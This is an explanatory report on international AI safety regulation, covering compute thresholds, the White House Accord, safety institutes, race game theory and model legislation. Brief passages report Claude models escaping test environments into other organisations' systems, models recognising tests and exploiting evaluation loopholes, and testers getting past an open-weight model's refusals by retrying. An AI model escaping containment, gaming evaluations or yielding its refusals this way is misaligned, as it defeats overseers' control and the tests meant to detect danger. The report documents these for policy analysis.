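# International cooperation on AI safety regulation, researchers' draft rules and public funding

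## What AI safety regulation is, and who makes it

AI safety regulation is the rules governments use to try to prevent serious harm from the most capable AI systems. It is narrower than AI regulation in general, which also covers privacy, copyright, discrimination and other issues. Nearly all of it is recent. Governments held their first summit on the subject at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the first laws with requirements for the most capable models followed in 2024 and 2025.

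The rules apply mainly to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and operating a web browser. Lawmakers need a measurable way to identify frontier models, and most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty or ban applies. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), while California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of frontier rules and proposals and finds that the EU regime reaches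 more models than any US state law, partly because EU officials can also designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk.

### The harms, and how researchers test for them

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Safety rules concentrate on a few of these risks. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to attack computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

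The evidence is uneven. For biological weapons, it consists largely of tests that failed to show that models were safe. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The evidence for cyberattacks is more direct, since companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in real operations. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Full loss of control has not happened, but smaller failures of the same kind have. By September 2026 Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta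 had also disclosed testing incidents.

US state legislators have limited their AI safety bills to catastrophic harms. According to CSIS, all the state bills it compared cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control, and most also cover loss of control. The bills set a casualty threshold of 50 to 100 deaths and an economic threshold of $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

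Safety research is work on measuring, preventing or containing serious harm from AI systems. It provides the tools that safety rules rely on, above all evaluations. These are structured tests of a model's capabilities or behavior that help assess its risks. For instance, researchers can test whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen by comparing how far novices get with and without the model. Such tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

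### Kinds of rule

Rules for frontier models differ in legal force. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, often at a government's request | Nobody, in law | White House Accord on Super Intelligence (2026) |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies and technical agencies | Nobody, until a law or contract refers to it | Voluntary guidelines on evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
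| Code of practice | Experts, companies and officials, usually under a statute | Those who sign, as a recognised way to meet the statute's duties | EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models |
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope, usually on pain of penalties | New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act |
| Treaty | States | The states that join, which must then apply it at home | Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights (2024) |

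A declaration is a joint statement by governments that creates no legal duty, so it belongs near the top of the table no matter how many countries sign it.

The rules have become similar in substance. CSIS found that all nine frameworks require a developer to write a safety framework, publish it (often with redactions), assess what its model could do, and take measures against the dangers it finds. Most also require developers to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down entirely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement.

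Legal force is a poor guide to how much a rule demands. An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. California's final text also leaves outside evaluation optional, while Illinois made it mandatory in SB 315. The companies behind the White House Accord, which has no legal force, have promised to hire outside auditors.

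### A voluntary commitment: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general; Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The text fits on one page. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

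- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to technical systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

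The September text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Under the White House statement, which Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company need only "aim" to convene its board committee by the same January date.

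These dates are for setting things up. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, so a company could meet the December deadline with a signed contract and no audit. No one can force the companies to keep their commitments, either. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but people close to the Accord disagree about how much remains to be done. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

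A voluntary commitment can still cause legal trouble for the company that makes it. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advised clients to think carefully before making such commitments and to check them against their duties under state and local law and against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

### Who tests a model, and who can stop it

Legislatures pass statutes and create and fund agencies. Regulators apply the statutes to particular companies. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and does or funds safety research. In most countries it is not a regulator, so if its staff find a dangerous capability, they can report it but someone else has to act.

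The EU AI Office comes closest to holding both roles. It is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is a research organisation inside a government department. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of AI's risks. It works with developers by agreement and has no licensing power.

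The US counterpart started as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but is still better known as CAISI. It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and help industry develop voluntary standards. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

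After Mythos, the White House briefly considered making some form of government review compulsory. The order that Trump issued in June 2026 instead asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials completed the testing framework under that order in August, but had not published it when CBS News reported on it again in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). A coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As long as the framework stays confidential, outsiders cannot judge how hard its tests are.

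The centre's independence is also in doubt. In November the Associated Press reported, in a story PBS News ran as *AP sources* (2026), that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre is tiny, lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. However, NIST lists at least one guidance document under the centre's new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation, so the halt was either recent or incomplete. Congress could make the centre more secure by establishing it in law. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but left the centre's funding for later.

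The US government can still restrict a model. On 12 June 2026, it used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Its power to do so came from trade law and was unrelated to the centre's testing agreements.

Ten institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published by Canada's industry ministry, ISED, describes their goal as "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025, when the UK also became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts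 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network can make one country's test results usable in another, but it makes no rules. In July 2026 its members completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose a test that fits the question, how to draw out a model's full ability, how to keep scoring and settings comparable, and what to log. China, which has several of the strongest developers outside the US, is not a member.

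### The research community

The phrase "research community" covers academics, non-profit staff, scientists at the government institutes and safety teams inside AI companies. They read the same papers and often move between these jobs. Company researchers know the most about unreleased models, but they work for firms that the rules would bind. Institute scientists answer to ministers. Academics and non-profit staff are freer to criticise, but they rely on grants or donors and may have to ask companies for access.

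The *International AI Safety Report* shows how far people with different views on AI can agree. More than 100 experts contributed, governments and international bodies nominated an advisory panel, and reviewers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues for treating AI as a normal technology. Bengio and colleagues worked with this group on a single account of the evidence and make no specific policy recommendations.

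Researchers' interests are easier to see when they or their employers propose rules. In 2025, Anthropic offered legislators its own transparency framework. CSIS counts it as one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compared, and the only one without security requirements. Light proposals from companies are why people worry about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to control. Such proposals are not necessarily bad, and companies may have sound reasons to prefer flexible rules. Still, when a sponsor says that "researchers" back a bill, there is reason to ask which researchers and who employs them.

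### Three tasks that depend on one another

Turning safety research into working rules takes usable draft text, agreement with other countries, and public money for more research. Each is hard to do well without the others. For example, a bill that bars the release of any model that would help a novice build a biological weapon needs a test to distinguish such models from harmless ones. In 2025, the developers' own tests could not do this conclusively. Better tests require funded research, preferably by people the developers do not pay.

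The bill would also have no force abroad, and models can cross borders. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, so anyone in any country can download and run them. AISI tested two recent Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Given that gap, a country that kept a dangerous cyber capability out of its own companies' products might gain less than a year before the same capability became available from abroad.

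## Deciding which rules need other countries

California, New York and the EU passed their frontier AI rules without waiting for other governments, and most safety rules can start that way. International agreements take a long time to negotiate and limit what each government can later change at home. Whether an agreement is worth these drawbacks depends on the rule, particularly on how much of its purpose would fail if no other country adopted a similar one.

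### The case for cooperation, premise by premise

Arguments for international rules usually rest on five claims: harm crosses borders, firms or models can move to countries with laxer rules, fear of a rival discourages caution, many states cannot test models themselves, and incompatible rules raise costs. Each claim is true of only some rules.

Some AI harms cross borders, most clearly the catastrophic ones. A pathogen spreads wherever people travel. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the 1977–78 influenza epidemic. Judging by its genetic sequence, the virus probably came from a research laboratory. A criminal can also use a model in one country to attack a hospital network in another. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harm is inherent in AI supply chains, because companies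 deploy the same systems worldwide, and that liability law confined to one territory will cover less and less of it. But many harms stay within one country. If a hiring tool in Lyon rejects qualified women, the victims, the employer and the court are all in France.

**Firms or models can move.** How easily a developer can escape a rule depends on what the rule applies to. A limit on training applies where the data centre is, so a company could train abroad instead. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, says in *AI Governance Day* that cooperation reduces the risk that developers and compute providers will move to places with less oversight. A condition on sales is harder to escape, since a company that moves its headquarters still wants the customers. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, weaken both kinds of rule, because people can obtain a model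 even in a country where the company neither trains nor sells it. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, describes how countries as well as companies can use regulation strategically in international competition. A threat to leave may be a bargaining tactic, so legislators should ask what the firm would lose by leaving.

**Fear of a rival discourages caution.** Theorists have argued this for years with little direct evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested it with 338 people who played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. Contrary to both hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance,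 players took no fewer risks when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, which raised the odds by a factor of about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Both findings come from exploratory analysis of individuals in a game where the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. Still, some companies already plan for how to respond if a competitor acts unsafely. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic's policy lets the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them.

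Few governments have the specialist staff, computing power and model access needed to test AI models. Development is also concentrated. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) reports that 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models came from the US, Western Europe or China. This is a good reason to share test results and train testers, but a weaker reason to adopt identical laws, because a country without a testing institute can rely on another country's findings if it trusts them.

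**Incompatible rules raise costs.** *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* (2026) describes how one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so its developer has to pay for two assessments and cannot be sure what either regulator will accept. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents as a sign that major jurisdictions still write their own rules and leave companies to satisfy all of them. The problem is smaller so far for frontier developers, because the nine frameworks that CSIS compared require much the same documents. Countries can also cut the cost without agreeing on a single text. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) recommends harmonisation and mutual recognition, in which each country accepts assessments done under another's rules.

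### Which policy areas gain most

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a method. They rated nine policy areas on four factors that give states a reason to cooperate:

- **Cross-border externalities:** effects on people abroad, which the country making the decision does not have to bear.
- **Regulatory arbitrage:** the chance to escape a rule by operating somewhere laxer.
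- **Uneven governance capacity:** differences in states' ability to understand, test and supervise AI.
- **Interoperability:** the benefit of having rules and technical methods that work together.

| Policy area | What it covers | Gain from international action |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Duties on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power | Strong |
| Content provenance | Ways to show where an image, video or text came from | Strong |
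| Model evaluations | Tests of what models can do and how they behave | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting and sharing reports of failures and misuse | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | The steps a developer takes to find and reduce risks | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal data | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where training data came from | Lower or mixed |
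| Chip distribution | Who may obtain advanced chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of groups | Lower or mixed |

All four factors support international cooperation on evaluations. A dangerous model can hurt people in any country, a developer could release it where nobody requires tests, few governments can run the tests, and the results are more valuable when other countries can use them.

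Cooperation can ease another problem with incident monitoring. The company that reports a failure bears the cost and embarrassment, while everyone else gets the warning. Mengesha describes preparedness in general as this kind of public good, which each party is tempted to let others pay for. Other fields have dealt with the problem by agreeing on duties before a crisis. The International Health Regulations require states to report outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents.

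Bias depends more on local law, language and social groups, so a common rule is likely to fit some countries badly. The low rating for chip distribution is more surprising, because people often propose controlling AI through chips. One likely explanation is that a handful of countries control the supply and can act without wide agreement. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the institutes behind the paper, concludes in *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* that governments should handle the four lower-rated areas nationally or with lighter cooperation.

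The ratings are about how much countries would gain from cooperation, which is separate from whether they can get it. A rule can do well on all four factors and still be out of reach because the countries that matter are rivals. Rivalry is not one of the factors, so a checklist for judging a proposed rule has to add it:

1. **Who gets hurt if the rule fails?** If nearly all the victims live in the country that makes the rule, national law is probably enough.
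2. **Can people get round it from abroad?** If a developer could escape by moving, attach the rule to sales. If users could download an equivalent model, the countries where such models come from need to take part.
3. **Would complying cost a developer or a country ground against a rival?** If so, work out what each side gains by complying and by defecting, as in the next section.
4. **Can the governments that must apply the rule carry out the tests?** If not, share results and expertise before trying to align the law.
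5. **Would companies do the same work twice?** Mutual recognition may solve this on its own.
6. **Which countries would deliver most of the benefit?** There may be only two or three.
7. **How long would the rule work if one country acted alone?** A few months may be enough to patch software, but not to prepare for a pandemic.

The bill in the earlier example, against releasing models that would help a novice build a biological weapon, needs cooperation from other countries, above all those with leading open-weight developers. The victims of an attack could be anywhere, users could download a substitute model, developers would worry about rivals, and few governments could check the results. A duty to audit hiring software for bias needs much less cooperation. At most, cooperation would let a company that sells the software in several countries reuse its audit.

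### What an agreement has to change

Suppose two countries each decide whether to make developers test their models before release. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each country, counting safety, commercial advantage and military advantage together.

| | B requires tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A skips tests** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

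If B requires tests, A gets 3 by requiring them too and 4 by skipping them. If B skips tests, A gets 0 by requiring them and 1 by skipping them. So A does better by skipping tests, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both skip tests and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both required them.

A promise does not help here, because each country gains by breaking it. Skipping gains a country exactly 1 in either case, so the agreement has to change the payoffs by making a country that skips lose more than 1, through a penalty or the withdrawal of some benefit. If the other side would detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 2; if it would detect a quarter, the penalty has to exceed 4. Weak checking therefore requires harsh penalties, which governments are reluctant to accept.

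Repeated dealings can replace a penalty. If each country requires tests only as long as the other does, and stops for good once it catches the other skipping, a country that skips gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. A country therefore does at least as well by continuing to require tests if the chance of another round is at least one in three. But a government that expects the winner of the race to dominate afterwards may not believe there will be another round.

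Now change two of the payoffs. Testing together is worth 4 to each country, and skipping alone is worth only 3.

| | B requires tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A requires tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A skips tests** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Each country now does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on how confident it is that the other will test. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, A should require tests whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. An agreement needs no penalties, but it must give each side good evidence of what the other is doing, for example by publishing test results or letting foreign evaluators observe. Without that evidence, two countries that both want to test can still both skip and get 1 each.

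The games differ in whether a country gains by being the only one to skip. A government will think it is in the first game if it expects a large advantage and little danger, and in the second if it fears that its own untested model could cause a disaster at home. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds the same pattern in a formal model of firms. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe one another well, they fall into a war of attrition. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, depending on the size of the winner's advantage and the risk of catastrophe.

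Research on the size of the danger can change what kind of agreement is needed. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate. Governments that disagree about AI's dangers have a similar problem, and they may not even agree on which game they are in. If country A would willingly follow safety rules as long as country B did, but B would rather skip them while A complies, an agreement built only on assurance leaves A at risk of following the rules alone.

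### Race models, and when information adds to the risk

The tables make caution a yes-or-no choice and ignore how close the rivals are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, take both into account in a model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
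- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

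Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), two teams take every precaution, while five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster.

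Knowledge changes these choices. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the biggest risks, since they have the most ground to make up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team: it equals the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one that is a full point ahead can afford every precaution. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

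| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race is safest when competitors know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If competitors already know their own, learning a rival's as well raises the risk in the first row of the table and lowers it in the second, where enmity is lower and precautions set a competitor back more relative to capability.

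In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added chance to a race between two states. State i beats state j with probability exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)], where k is capability minus safety and m is how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 73% at m = 10 and over 99% at m = 50. Risk usually rises with m, because reducing safety then improves a state's odds of winning by more.

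Information about a rival then has two effects. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the one behind sees little point in taking risks and the leader has room to be careful. When they learn they are close, they cut precautions to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes more dangerous than secrecy once m passes 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that, openness about capabilities makes the race safer.

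Four historical cases illustrate how secrecy and the distance between rivals can affect a race. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the US built missiles quickly. By 1961 the US had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, the two countries really were close, and the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed the US to speed up a programme it had given low priority. South Africa avoided a race by hiding its nuclear weapons programme. Many states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and have accepted treaty limits. These cases show that these effects are plausible, but they hardly test them, because there is only one case for each combination of secrecy and distance.

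In an extension of the model that is closer to the case of AI, the loser can also cause a disaster, for example by running risky tests of its own. States then take even fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* formally models when the state that is behind will use a risky technology. If that state is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up with the leader, so the danger grows as the gap closes.

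All these models simplify heavily by assuming one prize and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. Real AI companies release one AI system after another and can sometimes make a system safer without slowing down. The models are better for judging whether a change would raise or lower the risk of disaster than for estimating how likely disaster is.

The main lesson for anyone designing an agreement is to distinguish news about a rival's capability from news about its precautions. The race models show a danger only in sharing news about capability, while in an assurance game cooperation depends on each side knowing about the other's precautions. Countries can exchange safety methods and proof that tests took place without disclosing how strong their next model is. The results of a dangerous-capability evaluation are harder to share safely because they contain both kinds of information.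 Secrecy also makes trust, and so agreement, harder to build, as Armstrong and colleagues point out.

### How long a national release rule holds

A national release rule keeps a model with a dangerous capability off the domestic market until it passes a test or has adequate safeguards. The rule loses most of its effect when people can download an equivalent model from abroad. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, which gives an estimate of when that happens.

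GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was the strongest open-weight model AISI tested. On 70 short tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on whole networks, including one of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

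If open-weight developers abroad keep up this pace, a rule that delays release by two months would give testers time to find problems and the developer time to fix them before foreign models catch up. A permanent ban on releasing a new cyber capability would lose most of its effect within about half a year.

The true figure could be longer after a big jump in closed models' capabilities. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the gains that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Simple extrapolation would have put open equivalents online between August and November. However, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 in tests by AISI and its US counterpart but remained well behind the leading US models. The article suggests that distillation,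 or training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the gap. If trailing developers rely on distillation, blocking a release at home would slow them too, and the rule would stay effective for longer.

The time could also be shorter for other reasons. AISI did little to draw out the open models' full capabilities, so it probably underestimated them slightly, and someone could steal a closed model's weights before anyone abroad caught up. The figures cover only cyber capabilities, so they can't be used to make a similar estimate for biology.

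Open-weight models also come with fewer protections, and nobody can recall the weights after release. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Even so, a few months give defenders valuable time to find and patch weak points first, using the closed models. That is too little time for diplomacy. Even the network of safety institutes, which makes no rules, was founded a year after the Bletchley summit. Governments that want a common release rule for some capability therefore need to start negotiating before any model has it.

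### Objections

**One large market can set rules for everyone.** A company that must meet EU rules to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to apply them everywhere, a pattern often called the Brussels effect. The AI Act reaches foreign companies that sell there, and *Who Governs the Machine?* counts that reach among the ways states use AI governance to compete. This is a strong objection to seeking international agreement on duties such as publishing a safety framework, since a company can give the same document to more than one regulator. The objection is weaker for costly limits on what a model may do, because a company can meet those in Europe and sell a less restricted version elsewhere, or keep the model out of Europe. Control over access to the European market also gives regulators little power over someone who downloads weights from a foreign website, or over a government that builds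 a model for its own use.

**Chip supply is concentrated, so a few countries can act without the rest.** According to *The AI Regulator's Toolbox*, the US company Nvidia designs 80–95% of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes 90% of the best ones, and ASML of the Netherlands makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. ITU calls computing power a key lever because regulators can measure it and only a few companies and countries have the best hardware. Perhaps only three countries would need to agree, though they would still have to cooperate. Chip controls can limit who trains and runs the largest models, but they can't recall a model that is already online. Sastry and Heim (2024) warn that badly designed controls carry significant risks for privacy and the economy, and could concentrate power.

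**Restraint may hand the lead to a rival.** The strength of this objection depends on whether one country holds back or both do. Under Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs, and with the 15% risk of catastrophe that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assigns to racing, two evenly matched countries that race can each expect 0.85 × (1 − e/2), where e is enmity, or how much a country minds losing. If one gives up and the other, no longer under pressure, builds the technology safely, the one that gave up gets 1 − e. That is better than racing only if e is below about 0.26, meaning that the country does not much mind losing. If both take full precautions and their chances of winning stay even, each gets 1 − e/2, which beats racing at any level of enmity. So the objection is a good one against holding back alone when the rival is hostile, but not against holding back together, unless one side doubts that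 the other will keep its word.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether racing would protect a country. They argue that a US race with China could end with China ahead, make war more likely, or leave both countries unable to control what they had built. They also argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so a US attempt to win a race might start one. That argument depends on a judgement about China's intentions, which can change. They want the US to work on safety both alone and with others, and the work it does alone does not depend on that judgement.

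**A common rule can be weak or mistaken.** Negotiators may settle for whatever the most reluctant country will accept, or write a rule that suits the best-prepared firms. *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws* favours common standards but warns that they can entrench large companies and shut out small ones and firms from poorer countries. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of other international regimes and found both advantages and disadvantages in centralising. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several overlapping institutions to emerge, which would let small groups of willing countries move first. This arrangement also brings gaps and duplication, and governments could choose whichever forum suits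 them.

An agreement on minimum requirements limits the damage from a weak rule, because any country may exceed the minimum, but it helps less when the rule is mistaken. If every country relies on the same test and models learn to recognise it, every country will miss the same danger, which a different test might have caught.

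## Turning a research finding into a draft rule

Researchers usually end a paper with a recommendation such as "governments should require companies to report AI incidents". A legislator cannot introduce that as a bill until someone decides which companies must report which incidents, to which office and by when, and writes the answers in legal language. If nobody does this, the idea tends to be dropped, because legislators and their staff are short of time and favour proposals that are ready to use.

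Model legislation is the complete text of a bill that outsiders write for a legislator to adopt or adapt. One example is the Responsible AI Act of 2025, presented in *Model Legislation* (2025) by the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. CAIP published the bill with a two-page summary, a section-by-section explainer, a cost estimate and a policy brief. It invited congressional offices to use any part, with or without CAIP's name on it.

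Writing the text also exposed the problem of where to put the new office CAIP proposed. Congressional staff often asked which Cabinet department would run it. NIST employees told CAIP that their agency, which had seemed a natural home for the office, does not regulate and did not want to host enforcement. Academic papers rarely mention this. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

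A white paper can do almost as much as a bill if it is specific enough. *An Early Warning System for AI*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a budget, an estimate of the staff needed, a home for the new office and a step-by-step account of who would do what. A legislator who liked it could hand it to Congress's professional drafters to turn into a bill. The drafters could do much less with a suggestion that owners of advanced chips might have to register them. CAIP advised writing instead that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of all chips of two named types. Readers can then estimate the proposal's cost or object that it names the wrong department.

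### Eight decisions, in order

Each decision limits the ones after it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are good examples because they share most of their wording but differ in a few instructive places. Gluck compares the two laws in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*.

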